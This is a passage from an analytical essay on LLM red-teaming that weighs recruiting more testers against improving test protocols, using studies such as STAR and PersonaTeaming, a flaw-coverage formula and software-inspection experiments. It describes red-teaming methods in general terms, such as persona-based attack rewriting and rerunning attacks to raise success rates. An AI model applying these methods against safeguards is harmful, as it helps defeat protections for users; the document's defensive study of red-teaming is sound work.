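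This comparison depends heavily on which models are studied. When Feffer and colleagues added the better-defended frontier model as a sixth target, the estimated variation between models rose sharply, and the corresponding factor is about 5.7. The near-equality seems to describe five open models that are about equally easy to attack, rather than red-teaming in general.

Changing the type of harm testers look for also doesn't necessarily improve the protocol. A company worried about physical harm gains nothing by asking testers to look for psychological harm, even if they would succeed more often. The factor of 1.24 supports the more convincing point that a low success rate in an exercise is weak evidence about risks its instructions never mentioned.

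In the statistical model, the four features of the instructions accounted for about 6% of the variation in attack success, and adding the target, the type of harm and the template raised this to about 10%. Most of the rest came from differences between individual attacks and from chance. A percentage this small can still matter over thousands of attempts, but the instructions alone would be a poor predictor of whether a particular attack would work.

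No people took part in the study, which matters more for the budget. One language model did all the attacking in the main experiment, whereas a person might ignore a bad definition or get bored with an example. Feffer and colleagues cite experiments going back to 1957 in which telling people to be creative affected their answers, though later work found that the effect depended on the task and the other instructions. Instructions therefore probably affect human red-teamers too, but these experiments don't show how much or in which direction. The study also didn't vary the number of attackers or their pay, so it can't show whether money is better spent on new instructions or new testers.

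It also measured success rather than variety. If examples work because attackers imitate them, 217 successes could reveal fewer distinct flaws than 144 successes from attackers who had to devise their own attacks. Scoring that rewards variety can counteract this. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an automated attacker that earned rewards for attacks unlike its previous ones. Its attacks were considerably more varied than those from earlier general methods, and they remained effective.

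### Assigning testers to different areas

An organiser can also tell human testers where to search. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind did this in January 2024. The paper argues against simply buying more attacks because that is expensive and several people may still exploit the same weakness.

Their software generated a separate assignment for each conversation by randomly filling in a template. Each assignment specified which safety rule the tester should try to get the model to break, how aggressively to try, and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment. The tester also had to choose a topic before starting. For rules about hate speech and stereotypes, the assignment named a demographic group as the target. The 225 testers produced 8,360 conversations, averaging about 16 turns each.

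Weidinger and colleagues compared samples of the STAR conversations with samples from two earlier exercises that gave testers more freedom, one by Anthropic and one at DEF CON. They sorted the conversations into 20 groups by subject. The two groups centred on gender and racial bias contained about 42% of the STAR conversations, against 6% of Anthropic's and 3% of DEF CON's. The two groups centred on crime and malicious requests contained 36% of Anthropic's conversations and 4% of STAR's.

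The assignments clearly changed where people searched, but did not obviously make the search broader. *STAR* claims better coverage of the risks in its abstract, but its results support only the narrower claim that testers with detailed assignments covered about as much as testers with open-ended ones, in areas the organisers chose. That is still useful to a company that knows which risks it is worried about.

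Because the assignments combined race and gender, Weidinger and colleagues could check the combinations as well as each category separately. The model was no more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped text about one race or one gender than another, but it was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. An open-ended exercise could easily have missed this, because even a thousand additional conversations without assigned combinations might have contained too few relevant cases.

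The choice of judges also affected the results. Judges from the group under attack decided that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for judges from outside it. Attackers from the group were not significantly more or less successful than other attackers. For this kind of harm, an organiser might learn more by recruiting different judges than different attackers.

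The comparison with Anthropic and DEF CON was not a controlled experiment, because the exercises used different models and different people. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that the models' writing styles may have affected the grouping. They also warn that detailed assignments can hinder experts and that testers can keep only a limited number of requirements in mind. Their own exercise used at most five requirements.

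Assigning coverage can also increase the number of testers needed. Crossing six demographic groups with five kinds of use gives 30 combinations, and an organiser needs enough conversations in each to draw a conclusion. Adding four levels of aggression would make 120. If a detailed protocol has too few testers, most combinations will have very few conversations.

### What human testers did with better tools

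Controlled evidence on human red-teamers remains scarce. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) reports on 11 industry practitioners who tried three ways of writing attacks. They first wrote and revised attacks by hand, then spent about ten minutes with a tool that offered risk categories and attack styles. Finally, they spent about thirty minutes with a tool that rewrote attacks in the voice of a character they had described.

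All of them expressed surprise at what the final tool produced from their own characters, and said they would not have thought of those directions themselves. For several, its suggestions led to further ideas of their own. One said that inventing a character also made it easier to push towards sensitive material, because writing in the first person "felt too close". If better tools can change how people search, organisers can sometimes get new ideas without recruiting new people. This weakens an assumption behind the case for recruiting, that testers can't easily change how they think.

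Practitioners who made more edits to the tool's attacks had more successes, with a correlation of 0.79, while those who described more characters had fewer. One practitioner made nine edits and succeeded four times, while the one who described the most characters made three edits and never succeeded. But each edit is another chance to succeed, so the correlation may only reflect how many attempts each person made.

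Everyone used the three methods in the same order, so practice or tiredness could explain any difference between the methods. *PersonaTeaming* presents its figures as hypotheses and calls for a larger study that varies the order or gives different people different methods. A useful study would also randomly assign instructions, tools and team sizes while keeping the target and total budget the same. Feffer and colleagues likewise intend their simulations to motivate studies with human participants. Older trials of code inspection varied both people and method, but inspecting code is a different task from red-teaming.

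### The designer's blind spots

People who favour recruiting can reasonably reply that a protocol's writer can't assign testers to a risk the writer has never thought of. Such a gap affects everyone who follows the protocol, while a bad tester wastes only their own time.

Evidence from other crowdsourced work supports designing better protocols. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examined the instructions given to crowdworkers who helped write 14 datasets. On average, about 73% of the examples in a set of instructions followed the same short pattern of words, and workers tended to repeat such patterns in what they wrote. Hiring more workers under the same instructions would have produced more text with the same bias. The same applies to hiring more red-teamers, which is a reason to vary the instructions as well as to give people more freedom.

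The study behind KAIST's instructions is a stronger example for the recruiting side. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people who had experienced prejudice in South Korea for attending universities outside Seoul. The participants used that experience to work out how to get biased answers from language models. Kim and colleagues argue that outsiders may overlook this prejudice because it looks like a fair judgement of merit. The assignments in *STAR* named only race and gender, so they would not have directed testers to this prejudice, however many were recruited.

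But Kim and colleagues knew about the prejudice before they started. They chose the subject, screened 117 volunteers for relevant experience and wrote instructions that named the stereotype. They designed the protocol around people with particular knowledge, and a general call for more testers might have attracted none of them. Everyone followed the same procedure, so the study can't show how much the instructions added to what the participants already knew.

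An organiser can reduce the risk of blind spots by leaving part of an exercise open. Weidinger and colleagues suggest giving experts the assignments as a source of ideas rather than as strict requirements. Their data show that open-ended testing has blind spots too. Alongside the three red-teaming exercises, they examined conversations in which ordinary users had flagged a model's behaviour as undesirable. About 30% of these were in a group about advice and recommendations, compared with roughly 1% or less of the conversations from each exercise. Another 426 flagged conversations were in a group about software or images, which included one conversation from Anthropic's testers, 11 from DEF CON's and none from STAR's.

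## A model of where the two views part

People who favour recruiting more red-teamers and people who favour better protocols disagree about which approach uncovers more distinct flaws on a given budget. A short formula for the number of distinct flaws uncovered helps show when the choice matters.

### From one tester to many

Suppose a system has a fixed set of flaws, and p is the chance that one tester, working under a given protocol, finds a particular flaw. The tester misses it with probability 1 − p. If n testers work independently and each has the same chance, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one of them finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Adding this up over all the flaws gives the expected number of distinct flaws found:

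F(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p)^n]

The sum has one term for each flaw, and each flaw has its own p. The number of testers is n, and the protocol affects the sum by changing the values of p. The testers must be independent of one another, but the sum still holds if finding one flaw makes another easier to find, because expected values add even when the flaws are not independent.

*A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) used a simpler version for usability testing, which looks for the places where a product confuses its users. The model gives each person the same chance, λ, of finding any given problem, so n people find N(1 − (1 − λ)^n) of N problems. Nielsen and Landauer fitted this curve to 11 studies and got values of λ from 0.12 to 0.58, averaging about 0.31. Five people would find 84% of the problems at the average value, but only 47% at the lowest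 and 99% at the highest.

Both sides can find support in those values. When three groups evaluated the same banking system, λ was 0.21 for people with no special training, 0.38 for usability specialists, and 0.58 for specialists who also knew that kind of interface. But Nielsen and Landauer also cite a study of user tests in which the number of problems found correlated at 0.76 with the quality of the test procedures. The value of p therefore depends on both the kind of tester and the protocol.

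### A worked example

This example assumes a model with 100 flaws. Each tester has a 0.3 chance of finding each of 10 easy flaws, a 0.03 chance of finding each of 40 harder ones, and a 0.003 chance of finding each of 50 rare ones. An organiser with ten testers can either recruit ten more or improve the protocol enough to double each of these chances. The table shows the expected number of flaws found. Totals differ slightly because of rounding.

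| Flaws | One tester's chance | Ten testers | Twenty testers | Ten testers, every chance doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 easy | 0.3 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 40 harder | 0.03 | 10.5 | 18.2 | 18.5 |
| 50 rare | 0.003 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| All 100 | | 21.7 | 31.2 | 31.4 |

The two options are almost equal. Two testers who each have chance p of finding a flaw will find it with probability 2p − p², while one tester with twice the chance will find it with probability 2p. For a harder flaw (p = 0.03), these probabilities are 0.0591 and 0.06. The gap is wider for an easy flaw (p = 0.3), at 0.51 and 0.60, but ten testers find nearly all of the easy flaws anyway.

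A protocol that makes every tester better at everything is therefore much like a larger crowd, and it has the same diminishing returns. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) measured those returns for fuzzing, in which software feeds random inputs to a program. It uses the same formula, with n as the number of inputs. It drew on more than four years of computing time on almost 300 programs to estimate what faster testing would have achieved. Twice as many machines would find the same bugs in half the time, but each additional bug would multiply the number of machines needed. In the worked example, forty testers find 43.8 flaws and eighty find 57.2. Each doubling up to that point adds between 9 and 14 flaws and requires twice as many extra testers as the one before.

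Giving every flaw the same chance of being found would hide most of this difficulty. The average p in the example is 0.0435. With that value for every flaw, Nielsen and Landauer's version predicts that ten testers would find 35.9 flaws instead of 21.7, and that a hundred would find 98.8 instead of 61.1. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved that this kind of error always overestimates what repeated searches find. If one search has missed a fault, the fault is probably hard to find that way, so a second search of the same kind is more likely than average to miss it too.

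Nielsen and Landauer's curve fitted well for up to 15 people, but it is a poor guide to what a crowd of hundreds would find. They knew that some problems were easier to find than others, but argued that a single curve could still describe the whole set because the sum of independent random processes of the type they assumed is another process of the same type. That is true of the total number of sightings, but that total includes repeat sightings of the same problem.

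### Flaws that no one can reach

The case for a better protocol is clearest when the current one makes some flaws impossible to find. If p is zero, 1 − (1 − p)^n is zero for any n. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares software testing to a wildlife survey, in which a net can't trap species smaller than its mesh. Similarly, a fuzzer that only generates inputs up to a certain size can't trigger a bug that needs a larger one. In one of the paper's examples, a fuzzer tried 973 million inputs in a week and covered an estimated 99.7% of the program paths it could ever reach. That estimate excludes paths that only other kinds of input would take.

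Suppose the model in the worked example has another 20 flaws that appear only in long conversations, and the organiser has been cutting conversations short. If the organiser lifts the limit and each tester then has a 0.05 chance of finding each flaw, ten testers find about 8 of them, slightly fewer than the 9.5 extra flaws that ten more recruits would have found. Lifting the limit uncovers more flaws when there are more testers. With twenty testers, it uncovers 12.8 more flaws, while doubling the number of testers uncovers 12.7. With forty, lifting the limit uncovers 17.4 and doubling the number of testers uncovers 13.4.

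This is the strongest point in favour of protocols, but the organiser has to guess which restriction to lift. Lifting one that hides no flaws gains nothing, and nobody knows in advance how many flaws a restriction hides.

### Crowds that count as fewer people

Recruiting loses much of its value if testers aren't independent. Suppose 100 people enter a contest, but each runs one of four automated tools, and each tool always returns the same finds. The contest then has only four independent searches. If each tool has a 0.03 chance of finding a particular flaw, the crowd finds it with probability 11.5%. A hundred independent testers with the same chance would find it with probability 95.2%. Across all 100 flaws in the worked example, the crowd with four tools finds 12.8, which is less than a group of ten independent testers would find.

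Real testers seldom overlap so completely, since even people with the same tool choose different targets and follow up different leads. Researchers can measure the overlap from duplicate reports. Testers who all ask the same language model for ideas could presumably come fairly close to complete overlap, and their organiser might gain more from giving them different tools than from adding more people.

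Testers can also overlap less than they would by chance. If they divide the work, or avoid areas where they expect others to have looked, the crowd may find more than the formula predicts.

### Gains in one place and losses in another

So far, the improved protocol has raised the chance of finding some flaws without lowering it for any others. But testers have limited time, and if they spend more of it on one kind of flaw, they usually spend less on another. Suppose new instructions double every tester's chance of finding 20 of the 40 harder flaws and reduce it to zero for the other 20. The average chance is the same as before, but ten testers now find 9.2 of the 40 instead of 10.5. If five testers get those instructions and the other five get instructions with the opposite effect, the ten find 10.6, so specialised instructions do no harm here as long as different testers specialise in different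 flaws.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters trained 88 computer science students, half to check code by reading it and half to test it by running it. The students then looked for 16 faults the experimenters had planted in two simulated programs. The analysis included 27 code readers and 36 testers.

On average, a code reader missed 42.6% of the faults and a student running tests missed 48.3%, but the two methods had trouble with different faults. For one fault, 15% of the code readers missed it and 94% of the others did. For another, the figures were 78% and 19%. Littlewood and colleagues used these rates to calculate what pairs of students would miss:

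| Who looks for faults | Share of faults missed |
|---|---|
| One code reader | 42.6% |
| Two code readers | 24.4% |
| Two students running tests | 30.6% |
| One of each | 18.9% |

Adding a second code reader reduces the share of faults missed by about 18 percentage points. If the second person runs tests instead, the share falls by another 5 or 6 points, even though testing was the weaker method on its own. In this case, adding a second person helps more than varying the method, but an organiser already paying for two people would still gain from having them use different methods.

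These results come from students and planted faults, all of which either method could in principle detect. Littlewood and colleagues also proved more generally that if two rounds of one method would leave as many faults as two rounds of another, then one round of each leaves fewer, unless exactly the same faults are hard to detect with both.

### What each option costs

Doubling every p has about the same effect as doubling the headcount, so it is worth buying if it costs less than recruiting and supporting the extra people. For a typical user test, Nielsen and Landauer assumed a fixed cost of $3,000 plus $1,000 per person. At those prices, doubling a group of ten costs $10,000 and doubling a group of a hundred costs $100,000, while a new set of instructions costs the same to write for either group.

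Organizers of large exercises should therefore be more willing to pay for even small improvements of this kind. In a contest with 464 participants, raising every chance by a tenth would help about as much as adding 46 people. The advantage disappears if the improvement is longer hours or higher pay for each tester, because its cost then also rises with headcount.

The two options can also support each other. Nielsen and Landauer calculated that, for a medium-large project, the benefit per dollar was highest with about three users. When they added $20,000 to the fixed cost to cover producing a new version of the product before each round of testing, the best number rose to about seven. By the same reasoning, an organiser who has already paid for an expensive test environment should let more people use it.

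Sorting duplicates takes about the same amount of work with either option. In the worked example, twenty testers would submit about 87 valid reports, and so would ten testers with doubled chances. About 56 of the 87 would be duplicates. Invalid reports probably increase with headcount, especially in an open contest, while clearer instructions might reduce them.

### Severity, repeated runs and other limits

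The formula counts every flaw equally. An organiser can correct this by multiplying each term by the flaw's severity, but the two options in the worked example would still come out nearly equal, because they have almost the same effect on each harder or rare flaw. Weighting by severity favours better protocols only if the organiser can direct testers towards the worst flaws, and it favours recruiting only if the new testers are better at finding those flaws.

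In some fields, serious flaws are easier to find than minor ones. Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, reports that evaluators were more likely to find any given major problem than any given minor one, although they found more minor problems in total. The opposite may well be true in AI, since developers have good reason to put their strongest safeguards around the worst harms. If a serious flaw has a p of 0.003, ten testers have a 3% chance of finding it, and doubling either the headcount or p raises that to just under 6%.

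Repeated runs cause a larger problem. For a language model, p is the chance that a tester thinks of an attack multiplied by the chance that the attack works when they try it. Suppose one tester in ten thinks of a certain attack, and it works in one run out of 200. If each tester tries each idea once, p is 0.0005 and ten testers have a 0.5% chance of finding the flaw. If they try each idea 200 times, p rises to about 0.063 and their chance rises to 48%. Matching that with one try per idea would take about 1,300 testers. A rule about rerunning attacks is part of the protocol, so here changing the protocol helps far more than adding testers, as long as the organiser can afford 200 times as much model use.

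Rerunning an attack helps more with some requests than with others. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined records of repeated attacks on several companies' models, using 159 harmful requests, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. For each request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. For most models, that chance, averaged over all requests, shrank much more slowly, because a small share of requests had an extremely low chance of success on any one attempt.

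Published attack success rates are therefore hard to convert into values of p. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that some rates count a single try and others count the best of many. They liken comparing such rates to judging a medical treatment by comparing one group's two-year survival with another's three-year survival. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a high rate can also come from repeats of a single failure.

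The formula also requires each p to stay the same throughout the exercise. Böhme makes a similar assumption about fuzzers and acknowledges that it may fail for fuzzers that learn from earlier inputs. Human testers learn too, and developers may change the model during testing.

### What an organiser needs to know

Nobody knows the values of p in advance, and early results can be misleading. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* describes a program with about as many rare bugs as common ones. Early testing finds almost only common bugs, so extending the early curve would predict about half the true total. When testers stop finding flaws, the organiser therefore needs to know whether few flaws remain, the remaining flaws are rare, or the protocol prevents testers from finding them, because adding people would help only if the remaining flaws are rare.

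The organiser also needs to know how much the testers' searches overlap, since a hundred testers may be equivalent to only four independent searches or to nearly a hundred. Rewards are harder to place in the formula, because a larger prize might attract more testers, persuade the existing ones to work longer, or draw them all towards the flaws that pay best. Each of these would have a different effect on the number of distinct flaws found.

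The benefit of adding a tester also depends on who that tester is. For each flaw, a new tester raises the expected number found by their own chance of finding it multiplied by the chance that everyone else has missed it. The first tester in the worked example finds 4.35 flaws on average, but an eleventh with the same chances adds only about 1.1 new ones. Suppose a different recruit can't find any of the easy or harder flaws but has a 0.05 chance of finding each of the 50 rare ones. This recruit would look like a poor tester alone, finding only 2.5 flaws on average, but would add 2.4 new ones as the eleventh member of the group.

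## Experiments that varied both people and method

Researchers outside AI have tested parts of this question since the 1990s, with conflicting results. Most of their experiments concern usability testing or software inspection, in which people read code or planning documents to look for defects. Some experiments changed the number of people, some changed the method, and a few compared the two.

### More users or more tasks

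Lindgaard and Chattratichart (2007), in *Usability Testing: What Have We Overlooked?*, compared nine commercial teams that had run usability tests on the same interface. Each team had decided how many users to recruit and how many tasks to give them. The share of problems a team found correlated with its number of tasks but had no significant correlation with its number of users.

Tasks are part of the protocol, so this result seems to favour designing better protocols. But with only nine teams, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, so the number of users could have mattered a fair amount without producing a significant correlation. The teams also chose their own numbers of users and tasks, and the ones that wrote more tasks may have been more thorough in other ways.

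Two equally good teams with five users each could report very different results by luck. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (Faulkner, 2003) tested 60 users and then drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems, while others found only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of twenty found 95%.

These findings are compatible. Extra users help find more of the problems that a given set of tasks can expose, and adding tasks increases the number of problems that can be found. Faulkner's percentages are presumably based only on problems that at least one of the 60 users encountered, so they exclude problems in anything the test didn't cover.

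It is also unclear whether a red-teamer corresponds to a user in a usability test or to one of the specialists watching. Users are trying to get something done, while the specialists look for problems. Adding red-teamers may therefore be more like adding teams of specialists than adding users, and teams differ a lot in what they report. Creative Bloq's *Usability testing myths* reports that even when 15 or more teams tested the same product, about 60% of the problems were each reported by only one team. Some of this is because teams shortened their lists. Few reported more than 50 problems, because they thought a longer list would be unusable. Still, the result on users and tasks is only weak evidence against recruiting more red-teamers.

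### Two reviewers or four

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, randomly varied the number of code reviewers on a live project at Lucent Technologies, a telecoms company. Developers there were writing software for programmers of the company's telephone switches. Over 18 months, the researchers assigned one, two or four reviewers to each new piece of code, and sometimes assigned a second team to the same piece. They drew most reviewers from a pool of 11 experienced developers. The reviewers read the code separately, then met to agree on a list of defects.

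In the 88 inspections, two reviewers found more defects than one, but four found no more than two. The third and fourth reviewers added working hours but apparently no benefit. Two separate pairs did no better than one pair.

This result counts against adding people, but it is odd given what reviewers found before the meetings. Reviewers in teams of four each found as many defects on their own as reviewers in pairs did, and teammates seldom found the same ones, so the larger teams should have brought about twice as many defects to the meeting. Porter and colleagues suggest that the meetings eliminated this advantage because larger teams rejected more of the reported issues, possibly including real defects. Red-teamers who submit their reports separately don't have this problem, although overworked triage staff could have a similar effect.

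However, meetings can't explain the result for two separate pairs. Each pair held its own meeting, and the pairs had almost no findings in common, so together they should have clearly beaten a single pair. People may have made less effort when they knew a second team would read the same code, but it seems likelier that the experiment was too noisy to show the difference. A typical piece of code had about 300 lines, and the median inspection found 12 defects per thousand lines, or about three or four per piece.

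Porter and colleagues concluded that big improvements would have to come from better techniques for detecting defects. Their experiment did not test this, because none of their reviewers had a checklist or any other aid.

### Giving each reviewer a different job

A companion line of work did test techniques. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta kept every team at three people and changed how they searched. The teams read specifications, documents that set out what a planned system should do. All reviewers received a general description of the types of fault, and some teams also received a checklist of questions. In other teams, each member looked for a different class of fault by following a "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding that class.

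The researchers ran the experiment with 48 graduate students and then with 18 professional developers at Lucent. Reviewers had two hours to read each of two specifications, one for a water-level monitor and one for a car's cruise control. The table shows the average share of known faults that teams found.

| Method | Students, water level | Students, cruise control | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control |
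|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description only | 43% | 31% | 24% | 27% |
| Checklist | 41% | 24% | 17% | 15% |
| Scenarios | 57% | 45% | 43% | 33% |

Overall, scenarios raised the professionals' rate from 21% to 38% and the students' from 35% to 51%. If every fault were equally easy to find, the formula for independent testers implies that a second team using the older methods would have raised the professionals' rate to about 38% and the students' to about 58%. Because faults vary in difficulty, a real second team would have added less. For the professionals, changing the method therefore raised the rate at least as much as doubling the headcount would have.

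The researchers estimated that the scenarios covered only about half of the faults on the checklist, but teams using them found more faults in total by looking harder for fewer kinds. An organiser who copied this approach would need enough scenarios to cover the remaining kinds, and probably more people to carry them out.

The checklist was the industry's standard method, but it was no better than the general description, and the professionals did significantly worse with it. More detailed instructions therefore don't necessarily make a better protocol. A list of harm categories given to every red-teamer is more like the checklist than like the scenarios.

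However, the professionals' 38% comes from only four inspections by three teams, and other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) compared the same three methods in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* and found no evidence that scenarios worked better. Lanubile then tested the step-by-step guidance separately in *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*. The 43 graduate students used either scenarios or short checklists, both written from a particular point of view. The guidance made no detectable difference to how many defects they found, and they preferred the checklists.

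Evidence is also mixed on perspective-based reading, a related method in which each inspector reads a document from the viewpoint of a particular kind of user. *Assessing Defect Detection Performance of Interacting Teams* reports no significant difference between this method and checklists among 54 undergraduates, while professional developers at Bosch Telecom found more defects with perspective-based reading. Dividing up the search can plausibly help a lot, but the gain may not be as large as the one at Lucent.

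### When a new method beats another person

A few researchers have compared the effects of adding a person and changing the method on the same data. In *More Testers*, Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012) recalculate the results of an experiment by Wood and colleagues in which people tested small programs. On average, one tester found 56.5% of the defects, two testers using the same technique found 72.1%, and two using different techniques found 74.8%. Adding a second tester therefore raised the share by almost 16 percentage points, while using a second technique added fewer than three more. Among Littlewood and colleagues' students, who worked on railway software, adding a person also helped more than mixing methods, though the gain from mixing methods was somewhat larger than in Wood's experiment.

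The order seems to reverse in larger groups. *Influence of team size and defect detection technique on inspection effectiveness* (Biffl and Gutjahr, 2001) used data from a controlled experiment to model teams whose members did not communicate. The benefit of adding another inspector with the same reading technique shrank quickly as the team grew, and above a certain size a mix of techniques did better. *Investigating the defect detection effectiveness and cost benefit of nominal inspection teams* (Biffl and Halling, 2003) reached the same conclusion. According to Mäntylä and Itkonen, mixed techniques did better in that study from about five inspectors, but the difference was statistically significant only from eight, and then by a lenient standard.

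The number five doesn't carry over directly to red-teaming, because the changeover point, where a new method starts to help more than another person, depends on how much each person finds. If each inspector had a 15% chance of finding any given defect, five of them would find about 56% of the defects. If each red-teamer had only a 1% chance of finding any given flaw, it would take about 80 people to find the same share. Contests with hundreds of participants may well have passed the changeover point, but an exercise with a dozen testers probably hasn't.

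### The same hours split among more people

Mäntylä and Itkonen's own experiment came closest to holding total testing time fixed. Their students tested a text editor containing 24 planted defects and some real ones. In the first year, 79 students had two hours each. In the second year, 51 students had no time limit and averaged 9.9 hours each. Five of the time-limited students, working ten hours in total, found 71% more defects than one student with no limit.

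Both groups used two testing techniques, planning tests in advance and exploring as they went. The technique made no significant difference to the number of defects they found, although planned tests produced more invalid reports. Splitting the hours among more people therefore mattered much more here than changing the technique.

This comparison has some problems. The hurried students worked in a supervised classroom, while the others worked on their own and reported their own hours. The researchers also formed the groups of five afterwards by combining individual reports at random, so nobody had to run an actual group.

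Biffl and Halling's data show little or no advantage from splitting the same hours among more people. As Mäntylä and Itkonen read their charts, one inspector working for four hours found 18% of the defects, and two working for two hours each found 16%. With six hours in total, one inspector found 21% and three found 22.5%. But those inspectors had no deadline, and the researchers counted what each had found after two hours. Mäntylä and Itkonen think real time pressure would have changed the result. If they are right, the 71% came partly from a tight deadline, which is an easy change to the protocol, and partly from having more people.

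Counting hours also leaves out the effort of recruiting people and sorting their reports. Mäntylä and Itkonen recommend basing crowd size on how many duplicate and invalid reports the crowd produces and how efficiently the organiser can handle them.

### How far this carries over to red-teaming

Inspectors usually want the product to work and have nothing to gain by holding back a defect. A contestant competing for a prize may save an attack until it would earn the most, or keep reusing one that already works. Adding contestants could therefore produce more duplicate findings than adding inspectors would, and how many more would depend partly on the reward rules.

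Experiments on inspection also provide little evidence about repeated attempts, because a specification stays the same for everyone who reads it, while a language model's answers vary from run to run.

Red-teamers also have far more to search than the inspectors did. The cruise-control specification, which had 26 known faults, was 31 pages long, so three people could read all of it in two hours. Nobody can try everything that a person might ask a language model to do. This probably makes adding people, and giving them different areas to search, more useful in red-teaming than in inspection. The inspection experiments can't show which of these gains is larger.

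### Testing the choice directly on an AI model

Each of the most relevant AI studies covers only part of the question. Feffer and colleagues' simulations and *PersonaTeaming* varied the protocol but not the headcount. Everyone in a Gray Swan contest worked under the same rules, and Kennedy and colleagues' two exercises differed in too many ways to separate the effect of headcount from that of protocol.

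A crossed experiment would separate the effect of adding testers from the effect of improving the protocol. The organiser would recruit one pool of testers and randomly assign them to four groups: a small and a large group using a basic protocol, and a small and a large group using an improved one. All four would attack the same fixed version of the model, and would do so during the same weeks because conditions can change over time. At Lucent, the median inspection found 18 defects per thousand lines in the first phase of the project and 10 later, after the researchers had begun to drop some of the arrangements.

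Each arm should also have the same budget, so larger groups get fewer hours per person. Suppose each arm has $60,000, recruiting a tester costs $250, an hour of testing costs $50, and the improved protocol costs $12,000 to develop.

| Arm | Recruiting | Protocol | Left for testing | Hours per tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 testers, basic protocol | $5,000 | $0 | $55,000 | 55 |
| 80 testers, basic protocol | $20,000 | $0 | $40,000 | 10 |
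| 20 testers, improved protocol | $5,000 | $12,000 | $43,000 | 43 |
| 80 testers, improved protocol | $20,000 | $12,000 | $28,000 | 7 |

These prices are invented and leave out judging and model use, which the organiser would have to budget for or record separately. But they show why either group could do better. The 80 testers with the improved protocol have about half as many total hours as the 20 with the basic one, and would have to make up for this by searching more widely.

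The main outcome should be the number of distinct flaws. Judges would pool the reports from all four arms, without knowing which arm each came from, and group them by underlying weakness using rules written in advance. They would rerun each attack a fixed number of times so that a lucky success counts for less than a reliable one. They should also rate severity, since the arm with the most flaws might have found mostly trivial ones.

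The organiser could then compare how much the improved protocol helps the small groups with how much it helps the large ones. If the protocol lets testers find flaws that nobody could reach before, it may help more with 80 testers, provided they still have enough time. If it mostly helps each person find the easy flaws faster, it may help more with 20.

One group per arm would not be enough, because a single group might happen to include an exceptional tester. Five groups per arm would need 1,000 testers and cost $1.2 million at these prices. A cheaper option is to draw random subgroups from the testers in each arm, as Faulkner did with users, to see how much the results depend on who takes part. That works only if testers don't influence one another, so the organiser could not use a public leaderboard. Subgroups also can't replace the small groups, because 20 people drawn from a group of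 80 would have had 10 hours each instead of 55.

Even a well-run experiment would test only one improved protocol. The Lucent professionals did worse with a checklist that the industry regarded as good practice, so a poor result for one protocol wouldn't show that better protocols in general aren't worthwhile. Testing two quite different protocols would help, but it would require two more arms.

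## How often independent testers find the same flaw

An organiser who can't run a crossed experiment can still learn from ordinary records, because many organisations note when two people report the same flaw. The rediscovery rate is the share of flaws that more than one party found independently. When the rate is low, many flaws probably remain and the next recruit has a good chance of finding a new one, but when it is high, the recruit will mostly repeat other people's work.

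Heavy overlap in testers' findings can mean either that they have found nearly all the flaws or that the protocol led them all to test the same things.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Suppose two teams test the same system separately. One finds 30 flaws, the other finds 20, and 6 flaws appear on both lists. The larger team therefore found 6 of the smaller team's 20, or 30%. If those 20 are a fair sample of all the flaws, the larger team found about 30% of the total, so there are about 100 flaws. In general, if the teams find a and b flaws and share m of them, the estimated total is:

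N = (a × b) / m

The two teams found 44 different flaws between them, which leaves about 56 that neither team found. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch and count how many marked ones turn up in a later catch.

The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. If there are 100 equally findable flaws and two teams find 30 and 20 of them, the teams will have between 3 and 9 flaws in common about 95% of the time. Three shared flaws would give an estimate of 200 flaws in total, and nine would give 67.

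Unequal difficulty is a worse problem because it lowers the estimate however much data the organiser collects. The earlier example had 10 easy flaws, 40 harder ones and 50 rare ones. If two separate teams of ten testers search that system, each finds 21.7 flaws on average, and they share 12.2. The formula gives about 38 flaws instead of 100. The teams have found 31 between them, so the organiser would expect to find only 7 more, although 69 remain.

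The error arises because both teams find nearly all the easy flaws, which make up 9.4 of the 12.2 flaws they share. Judging each team by the other's list therefore makes it look much more thorough than it is.

Differences between the teams can make the estimate too high. If two teams test different parts of a system, they find no flaws in common, and the formula gives no finite answer. The estimate is most useful as a minimum, and only when both teams have similar skills and have searched the same parts of the system.

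### What software vendors recorded

Ozment's 2005 paper *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* tested an argument by Eric Rescorla. Rescorla thought that two people would seldom find the same vulnerability, so attackers would rarely have found the ones that well-meaning outsiders reported. He also thought that publishing a fix might do harm by telling attackers where to look.

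Ozment examined Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which sometimes credited several people with finding the same vulnerability. Those people might have worked together, so Ozment checked their own published reports or wrote to them. Of the 182 vulnerabilities for which Microsoft credited anyone, 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders. In one case the second report arrived nine days after the first, and in another about fifteen months after.

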